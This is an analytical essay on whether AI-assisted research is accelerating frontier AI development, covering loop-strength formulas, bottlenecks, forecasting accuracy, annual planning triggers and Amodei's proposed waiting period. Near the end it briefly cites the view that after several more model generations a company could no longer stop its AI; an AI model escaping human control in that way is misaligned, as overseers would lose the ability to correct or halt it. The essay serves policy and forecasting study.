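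The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. He concluded that Claude could lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd had been more cautious in the spring. His new projection assumes that the share will keep rising along the same curve and relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

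Before METR's work, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for those Epoch AI uses, which would inflate the company's version of the index score. METR also listed overfitting to benchmarks among the reasons its estimate could be too high, although it had suggested the opposite too, that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do. The public evidence does not show which is right. Independent testers could help by running Anthropic's past and present models on problems the company has never seen.

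Brinsa objected mainly to the public seeing so little of the evidence so late, and less to the estimate itself. If models help build their successors, a company can use an unreleased model for months before outsiders learn how capable it is. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would give legislators the full report without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

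## Calculating whether the feedback can sustain itself

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that pace could fade, hold steady or keep rising. The outcome depends on loop strength, which measures how much, proportionally, better algorithms speed up later algorithmic progress through AI's own research. With a loop strength above 1, progress would keep speeding up even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues derived a formula for loop strength in September 2026, and their rough estimate was below 1 but rising.

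### Elasticities and diminishing returns

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. When an elasticity is constant, the output is proportional to the input raised to the power of the elasticity, so four times as many researchers would make twice as many discoveries (4^0.5 = 2).

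Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In a common version of that model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and k is a constant. Research effort combines human researchers, experiment compute and the work of AI systems. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress to effort, and β (beta) measures diminishing returns, or how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as algorithms improve. If λ and β are both 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort doubles too.

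In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI research may face equally strong diminishing returns, but unlike the products of those industries, AI can do some of the research.

### Deriving the condition

Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models c% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by u%. If nothing else changes, research effort is proportional to A^(u × c). Substituting this into the formula for the growth rate gives

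g ∝ A^(λ × u × c − β)

The growth rate rises with efficiency if λ × u × c is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ/β) × u × c > 1

The left side is the loop strength. Here λ/β is the return to research, u is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and c is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

The table shows the effect of quadrupling efficiency while staff and computing power stay fixed, with λ and β both equal to 1. Research effort would also have to quadruple to maintain the pace.

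| Loop strength | Research effort | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.25× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 0.5× |
| 1 | 4× | 1× |
| 1.2 | 5.3× | 1.3× |

If the value is below 1, AI's help slows the decline but cannot stop it. The elasticities can also change as models improve, so a value that is above 1 this year might not be above 1 next year.

### Estimating the return to research

Nobody has to measure λ and β separately. If efficiency has grown at a constant rate for years, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

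return to research = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort

Research effort has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues measure its growth by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. A company that divides its budget well gets the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input, so each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If the company divides its budget badly, the shares reflect only what it believes about the inputs.

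Here is an illustration with round numbers. Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. Staff numbers grow 2.5-fold and account for a third of spending, while experiment compute grows 3.3-fold and accounts for two thirds. In natural logarithms:

growth in efficiency = ln 3 = 1.10

growth in research effort = ⅓ × ln 2.5 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 = 0.31 + 0.80 = 1.10

The return to research is 1.10/1.10, or about 1. It would be 2.1 if efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is the higher estimate for the whole training process.

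The illustration leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which was small when researchers made the threefold estimate but no longer is. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Combining a recent efficiency figure with the old inputs would therefore overstate the return.

### How a loop strength below 1 can double the pace

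In practice, staff and computing power keep growing. Part of the growth in research effort then comes from these outside inputs and part from better algorithms. If s is the loop strength, then on a steady path

growth in efficiency = growth due to outside inputs + s × growth in efficiency

Solving for growth in efficiency gives

growth in efficiency = growth due to outside inputs × 1/(1 − s)

If the feedback strength is 0.5, the multiplier is 2. The outside inputs contribute one unit of growth, AI's response to that unit adds half a unit, the response to the half adds a quarter, and the total approaches 2. If outside inputs alone would triple efficiency every year, the loop raises this to ninefold, because doubling the logarithmic growth rate squares the yearly factor. Efficiency then grows ninefold every year, with no further acceleration, as long as the outside inputs keep growing at the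 same rate. If they stopped growing, progress would slow.

A company can therefore double its pace without a self-sustaining loop. The multiplier is also very sensitive to the feedback strength, s, near the threshold. It rises from 5 when s is 0.8 to 10 when s is 0.9, so a small error in estimating s could cause a large error in the predicted pace.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, with efficiency and research effort both tripling each year. They estimated how much efficiency improves capability by comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute help equally. By this estimate, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points.

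For a loop strength of 1, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, so a whole point must raise it by 1/0.065, or about 15%. In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Their estimate of the actual response uses a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. For the later uplift, they used the fourfold gain that engineers reported in Anthropic's staff survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). This implies a loop strength of about 0.56, enough to make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast on a steady path.

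The 9% is probably too high as an average for that period. The authors think the staff overestimated their uplift, and the survey measured people's productivity, which is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That works out to 3% a point, which gives a loop strength of 0.19.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Newer models have better algorithms as well as more training compute, so comparing models may overstate the effect of compute. Before 2024, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year while effective compute grew about 15-fold. This implies a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.03 points, less than half the paper's figure. The table shows how the threshold changes with the number of points added per 1% gain and with the estimate of algorithmic progress.

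| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold if 1% adds 0.065 points | Threshold if 1% adds 0.03 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 33% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 16% |

The 9% estimate exceeds the threshold in only one of the four cases. That case may count AI's help twice, because the tenfold figure is recent and could already include it. The calibration therefore suggests a loop strength below 1 but doesn't rule out a higher one.

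### Evidence that the response is rising

The current value could be much higher than an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect the response to keep increasing.

Staff surveys suggest the same. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that Anthropic employees' estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, or about 8 points in seven months. That 3.2-fold increase over 8 points is about 15% a point, which is at the paper's threshold. But Anthropic's models improved faster than the industry's best score in that period, and over 16 points the same increase is only 7% a point. Coding is also only part of research, and the forecasters think employees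 probably overestimate the gain.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from METR's assessment. They calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and infer that each additional ECI point had recently been multiplying uplift by a larger factor than before. Extending that trend, they get a superhuman AI researcher in July or December 2027, depending on when they assume the speed-up began. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team without AI. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, so either its assumptions about the loop were too pessimistic or METR's estimate is too high.

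A randomised trial could measure the response more directly by giving some researchers a better model than others. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

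The response per point is this gain spread over the gap between the two models' ECI scores. With a 10-point gap, a 1.8-fold gain is 6% a point. The response would reach the paper's threshold only if the gap were less than about 4 points. The trial also used one well-defined task, and research as a whole should respond less.

### Cotra's calculation from a doubled pace

Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding. If Anthropic's progress has doubled because of AI, how much faster must its researchers be working?

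1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. If they used to supply half of the total, they must now improve 3 times as fast, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
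3. **Allowing for diminishing returns.** Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about tenfold.

The tenfold figure refers to speed, not the number of researchers. Cotra calls it very uncertain but finds it close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

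The second step depends heavily on experiment compute staying on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone would take 7.4 times as much labour. If experiment compute also triples relative to its old trend, labour only has to triple. Tadepalli concludes that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%.

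Redwood Research had estimated in April that speeding up labour fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. That suggests doubling the pace of progress would initially require speeding up labour by not much more than fourfold, which is near the bottom of the range Cotra gives before allowing for diminishing returns.

### Whether the two estimates conflict

Cotra estimates that a tenfold total speed-up of labour is needed to explain the current pace, while Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% is for the rise in research effort with each ECI point. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, a tenfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by √10, or about 3.2. Over 16 ECI points, that is 7.5% a point. Anthropic's internal models in October were probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the figure lower. A tenfold labour speed-up is therefore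 compatible with a loop strength below 1.

The doubled pace is compatible with it too. On a steady path, algorithms improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast would imply a loop strength of 0.60 to 0.67. But Anthropic had been speeding up for only about a year, which is probably too short to reach a steady path. Its growth rate could still be climbing towards a higher steady level, or it could soon fall as the easier improvements run out.

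Cotra expects researchers to speed up increasingly as models improve, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome requires the acceleration to compound, which a loop strength of 0.6 would not allow. Cunningham and colleagues used data from before METR's assessment and found that the strength was below 1 then, but allowed that it could soon pass 1. If the pace is still rising in late 2027 without faster growth in staff or compute, that would support Cotra's expectation.

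### Experiment compute

Researchers who work faster may just spend more time waiting for chips. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the running time of experiments would be the main constraint if AI labour were abundant. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute. O'Shei's *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) likewise argues, in reply to Cotra, that faster coding shifts the bottleneck to hardware and the checking of results.

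How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and experiment compute stays fixed, with labour and compute each weighted one half.

| σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
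| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |

When σ is below 1, even infinitely many AI researchers would soon run into a ceiling. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI laboratories from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Their results were inconclusive, as one estimate suggested that labour and compute are good substitutes and another that they can hardly replace each other. Much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments are informative enough, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them.

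METR's findings are some evidence against the strictest limit, the ceiling of 2 in the table's first row. That ceiling cannot be right if AI labour made algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast with no extra experiment compute. The evidence is much weaker if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also rose.

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the loop could sustain itself once AI did all the research. They found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, which implies a return above 1, but they listed fixed computing power as a major obstacle. A later Forethought report by Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree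 about how much limited computing power would slow progress.

A laboratory could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra staff or extra compute, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they expect little from either alone but a lot from both, labour and compute are poor substitutes. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how it allocates compute, which should help outsiders check whether its experiments got more of it.

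### Human judgement

AI is much better at carrying out a well-specified experiment than at deciding which experiment is worth doing. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude matched or outperformed skilled people at carrying out such experiments, but that "large performance gaps persist" when it has to choose goals. If choosing goals and interpreting results took up 20% of a researcher's time before AI, and AI cannot speed up either, the researcher could work at most five times as fast, even if everything else became instantaneous. A tenfold speedup would be possible only if those two tasks had taken up no more than 10% of the researcher's time.

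METR's July test of agents on the NanoGPT program shows a similar limit. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, much sooner than the gains from human work. Cunningham and a METR colleague, Manish Shetty, compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach but don't get to higher branches by searching longer.

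However, researchers may need less judgement when experiments are easy to set up. A team with enough compute to test all twenty of its ideas does not have to guess which three are best. Compute can therefore partly replace judgement, so the two bottlenecks are not independent. Better models may also find harder improvements. The agents in that July test made real improvements where earlier ones had made none.

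### Data

Beren Millidge argues that better data caused most of what analysts call algorithmic progress. If he is right, automating the design of algorithms would speed up only a small part of that progress. Each gain in efficiency would depend on a supply of good data that might not keep up. This would lower c, the term in the formula for how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

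How much a data shortage would limit the feedback depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text gives a one-time gain, which AI could bring forward but not repeat. Training tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in quantity, and AI could help design them. That would make data part of the feedback loop, at least in subjects where answers can be checked reliably. The 2024 study of pre-training by Anson Ho and others also suggests that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If so, a shortage would matter less.

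### Parts of the system that AI cannot improve

A strong feedback loop can weaken as AI improves training. Suppose training has two processes that each account for half the cost, and the loop strength would be 3 if AI could improve both. If AI can improve only one, the actual strength depends on that process's share of the remaining cost, which shrinks as AI makes the process cheaper.

| Improvement in the process AI can help with | Its share of remaining cost | Total cost | Loop strength |
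|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 1.5 |
| 2× | 33% | 75% | 1.0 |
| 10× | 9% | 55% | 0.27 |

The loop starts well above the threshold but falls to it after the total cost has dropped by only a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI will almost certainly help more with some parts of training than with others. A natural limit on improvement has the same effect. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that use.

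A spurt can still be very large. If AI could improve the processes behind 99% of the cost, efficiency could rise almost 100-fold before the remaining 1% prevented further gains. In the meantime, AI might also learn to improve the remaining processes.

Training compute could be a harder limit, because many past algorithms helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a level set by the available training compute. Above that level, automated researchers could keep inventing better methods, but models would not improve until the company bought more chips.

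The paper also gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute kept growing and they had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers could look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how much there is to find.

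### Acceleration in narrow capabilities

The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad capabilities, which determine AI's effect on the economy. The condition for accelerating algorithmic progress includes only the narrow capabilities.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if they continue to benefit from better algorithms. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles from 1 to 2, while the share that carries over to broad capabilities falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The rate of broad progress, which is the product of the two, then falls from 0.5 to 0.4. This could happen if progress in fields such as medicine or management depended on data that better algorithms could not replace.

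The existing measurements would not reveal such a split. Lorica points out that much of the evidence in METR's assessment comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the doubling extends to messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, an acceleration in easily checked work, including software and much of mathematics, is more likely than a broad one.

A narrow acceleration could also end sooner. If AI gets better only at raising benchmark scores, it might never produce the deeper advances that research needs, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. But a narrow system might find such an advance while optimizing for a score, and progress would then quickly broaden.

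### Adding the economic loops

So far the condition has treated computing power as an outside input. If AI earns the money that pays for chips, compute becomes part of the loop. Leaving out data, and counting compute as a fraction e of research effort, the condition of Cunningham and colleagues becomes

r × u × c + y × c + r × y × c × e > 1

Here r is the return to research, and y is the response of income to AI capability. The first term represents the research loop, the second income spent on training compute, and the third income spent on experiment compute. The formula assumes that compute spending rises in proportion to income.

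For a rough illustration, take AI companies' revenue, which has tripled each year while the best ECI score rose by 14 points. If rising capability caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 8%. With r = 1, e = ⅔, and the paper's values for the research loop, the three terms are

0.56 + 0.51 + 0.34 = 1.41

The sum exceeds 1, although no single term does. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.03 ECI points instead of 0.065, the sum falls to 0.65, so the uncertainty about this one number is enough to change the conclusion about whether the feedback can sustain itself.

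Both estimates are probably too high, because revenue also grows when more people adopt existing models. They also assume that a company can keep buying chips without pushing up the price. That is roughly true for one company with a small share of the market, but the whole industry cannot buy more chips than manufacturers produce.

The two economic terms are close to zero for the economy as a whole. In the survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years. If the ECI gained 42 points in that time, each point would add about 0.02% to output, compared with 8% to AI companies' revenue. AI companies can keep expanding for some time by taking a larger share of existing spending. After that, growth in their computing budgets would depend on AI's much smaller effect on total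 output.

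## Planning on annual cycles when the pace may change

An institution that sets its budget and rules once a year has to estimate how capable AI will be while those are in effect. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at three doubling times, all within the range of recent estimates.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 11× |
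| 4 months | 8× | 64× |
| 105 days | 11× | 124× |

The fastest case is 3.4 times the slowest after one year and 11.5 times after two, because doubling the delay squares the ratio. Planning is difficult because nobody knows which rate will hold, and the rate may change after the plan is written. A planner who knew that the horizon would grow eightfold every year could allow for it.

Many institutions make annual plans that extend two years ahead. US federal agencies submitted their budget requests for fiscal year 2028 to the White House in September 2026. The president is due to send the budget to Congress in February 2027, for a fiscal year that runs from October 2027 to September 2028. Suppose an official assumed in September 2026 that AI could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. By the end of that fiscal year, the figure would be about 430 hours if it doubled every seven months,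 or about 5,000 hours (two and a half working years) if it doubled every 105 days. If Congress misses the October deadline, agencies usually continue at the previous year's funding and cannot start most new programmes, which adds to the delay.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

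### Institutions that had to change their rules

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, used to rely on a practical limit to how fast people could write. Volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who submitted far more than that. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363, and that month's papers generated nearly 9,000 support tickets.

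The site changed its rules three times in a year. From 31 October 2025 it required proof of peer review for survey articles and position papers in computer science (Singh, 2025). In May 2026 it announced a ban on authors who submit AI content, though critics doubted it could enforce this on such a scale (Inside Higher Ed, *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”*, 2026). On 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three submissions active at once (Avasthi, 2026).

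arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns, as telescoper (2026) points out. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. Avasthi's objection is more basic. The cap matches the flow of science to the time that volunteers have, although researchers with AI tools may now get real results in days instead of months. A quick rule change can relieve the moderators without settling how much good work the system should handle.

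The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental submission rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, the submissions are public, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. STOC can change its rules only once a year, so if the experiment fails, the committee will have to wait until the 2028 conference to try something else.

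GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, had a similar problem with computing capacity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that GitHub processed about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was processing 275 million a week, an annual rate of 14 billion. A company that had planned for its traffic to triple would have needed almost five times the capacity it had planned.

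Legislation takes longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the long-run doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would have doubled about nine times between the proposal and the start of enforcement.

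The Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which are presumed to pose systemic risk. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute was already 50 times that in July 2025. But the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so this part of the Act can adapt faster than the rest.

Even a six-month cycle can be too slow. Between Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026, its estimate of the share of research that Claude leads rose from less than 1% to 26%. Amodei has since proposed tying risk assessments to events instead of dates. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed law would require an assessment every time a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally.

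### How well forecasters have done

Annual planning would be much easier if forecasters could predict the pace of AI progress a year or two ahead. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI did the same for a survey of forecasts about 2025. The table combines results from both.

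| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
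| Cybench (computer security), 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use), 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath score, 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a Millennium Prize-type problem until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

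Raising every forecast in response would be risky, because the direction of past errors is an unreliable guide to the next one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd found that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the milestone forecasts in an older survey of 352 AI experts "just right" overall.

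Todd attributes his forecasting errors partly to not knowing whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, which often led him to forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. Forecasting the midpoint is a reasonable way to reduce the average error, but an institution that plans for it may be prepared for neither trend.

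Forecasters also give ranges that are too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right. A planner with a single expert's 90% range should therefore prepare for results well outside it.

Revising a forecast frequently does not guarantee a better one. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. A month later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra then expected more than 100 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). In November the best models could reportedly complete tasks of about a working week (40 hours). METR had changed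 its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the January forecast was too low and the February one too high.

### What an annual planner can change

The simplest change is to review the plan more often. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows eightfold between annual reviews but only 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. Reviews take staff time, and people cannot carry out a plan well if it changes every quarter. Reviews are getting cheaper, though. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while specialised AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Planners also need answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if an agency doubled its testing staff, and it is less clear how well AI systems answer those.

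A trigger is a measurement that prompts a specific action when it passes a threshold. The institution agrees on the action in advance, so it doesn't have to spend months debating whether the evidence is strong enough. Poor triggers are set off by random variation, or measure something that no longer matters by the time it changes.

With a reserve, planners can act on a trigger before the next budget, but they give up whatever the money would otherwise have achieved. Suppose holding back $1 million gives up $100,000 of benefits, and having the money early would be worth $500,000 if progress sped up. The reserve is then worthwhile if the chance of a speed-up is above 20%. Managers often spend whatever is left before the year ends, so the reserve needs a rule that lets unspent money carry over.

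Delegated authority lets a named official or agency act between cycles, as the European Commission can with the AI Act's threshold. This saves time but gives unelected officials more power, and they may use it badly. The law can reduce that risk by limiting what they may change and requiring them to explain each decision.

Planning for several rates of progress takes longer, and most of the work is wasted because only one rate occurs. An institution can save effort by first identifying actions that make sense at every rate, such as keeping a list of the systems that depend on AI, and then writing separate plans only for the choices that differ. For example, a university could keep the same teaching budget whether progress continues at a steady rate, jumps once or accelerates, but write three versions of its examination rules.

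### A trigger worked through

Suppose an agency that tests software for public hospitals writes its plan in January. It assumes that the best ECI score will rise by 14 points a year and wants to know quickly if the pace doubles.

1. **Measure.** Every three months, staff compare the best ECI score with the planned line. After six months, for example, the plan assumes a rise of 7 points.
2. **Threshold.** The trigger fires when the score is more than 5 points above the line.
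3. **Action.** One reading above the threshold leads to a review within two weeks. Two in a row release a $2 million reserve for automated testing.

The chance of a false alarm depends on the noise in the readings. Suppose that measurement error and the timing of releases shift the score randomly around the true trend, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the shifts in different quarters are independent. If the pace hasn't changed, each reading has a 4.8% chance of being above the threshold.

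| Rule | False alarm within a year | Doubled pace detected within 6 months | Within 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above the threshold | 18% | 83% | 99% |
| Two readings in a row | 0.7% | 23% | 73% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates false alarms but usually takes longer to detect a real change. The agency therefore uses one reading for a cheap, reversible action and waits for two before it spends $2 million. One reading would be enough if the spending were reversible too.

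In practice the errors are not independent. One model may hold the record for two quarters, and an error in its score would then affect both readings. The agency can require the second reading to come from a different model, preferably from another company, though this could delay a true alarm. It should also replace the measure if the best models approach the maximum score on the underlying benchmarks. Public scores leave out unreleased models, so the trigger could fire months after progress speeds up inside a laboratory.

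METR's time horizon would have been a poor choice for this trigger in early 2026, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covered more than a year of growth at a four-month doubling time. The agency would also need to define its units of time. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* projected from the 12-hour estimate that AI would complete week-long tasks in 2028. That date fits a seven-month doubling time if a week means 168 hours, but a 40-hour working week would move it to early 2027.

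### Amodei's proposed waiting period

Governments could slow frontier AI development instead of making institutions faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on reducing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

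One of the principles is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable frontier model could help improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Parekh says exempts safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

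A 60-day wait would delay progress by less than 60 days, because researchers could still use the previous model. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days delays progress by W × (1 − 1/r) days.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2× | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
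| 5× | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The wait therefore has little effect when each model helps build the next only slightly more than the last one did, and more effect as feedback gets stronger. It would also set a minimum length for each generation. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. An explosion in the strict sense needs generations that keep getting shorter, so any fixed wait would prevent one if companies obeyed it.

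Companies might find ways around it, for example by releasing a series of small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater". Regulators would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, even though the same model may write code for both.

Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14 days are far too few. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that after six more generations the company could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. He also argues that a company on course to cause a catastrophe should delay it even if its competitors do not, but Amodei has not adopted the longer wait unilaterally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) shares the concern that Anthropic's example also encourages its competitors to race.

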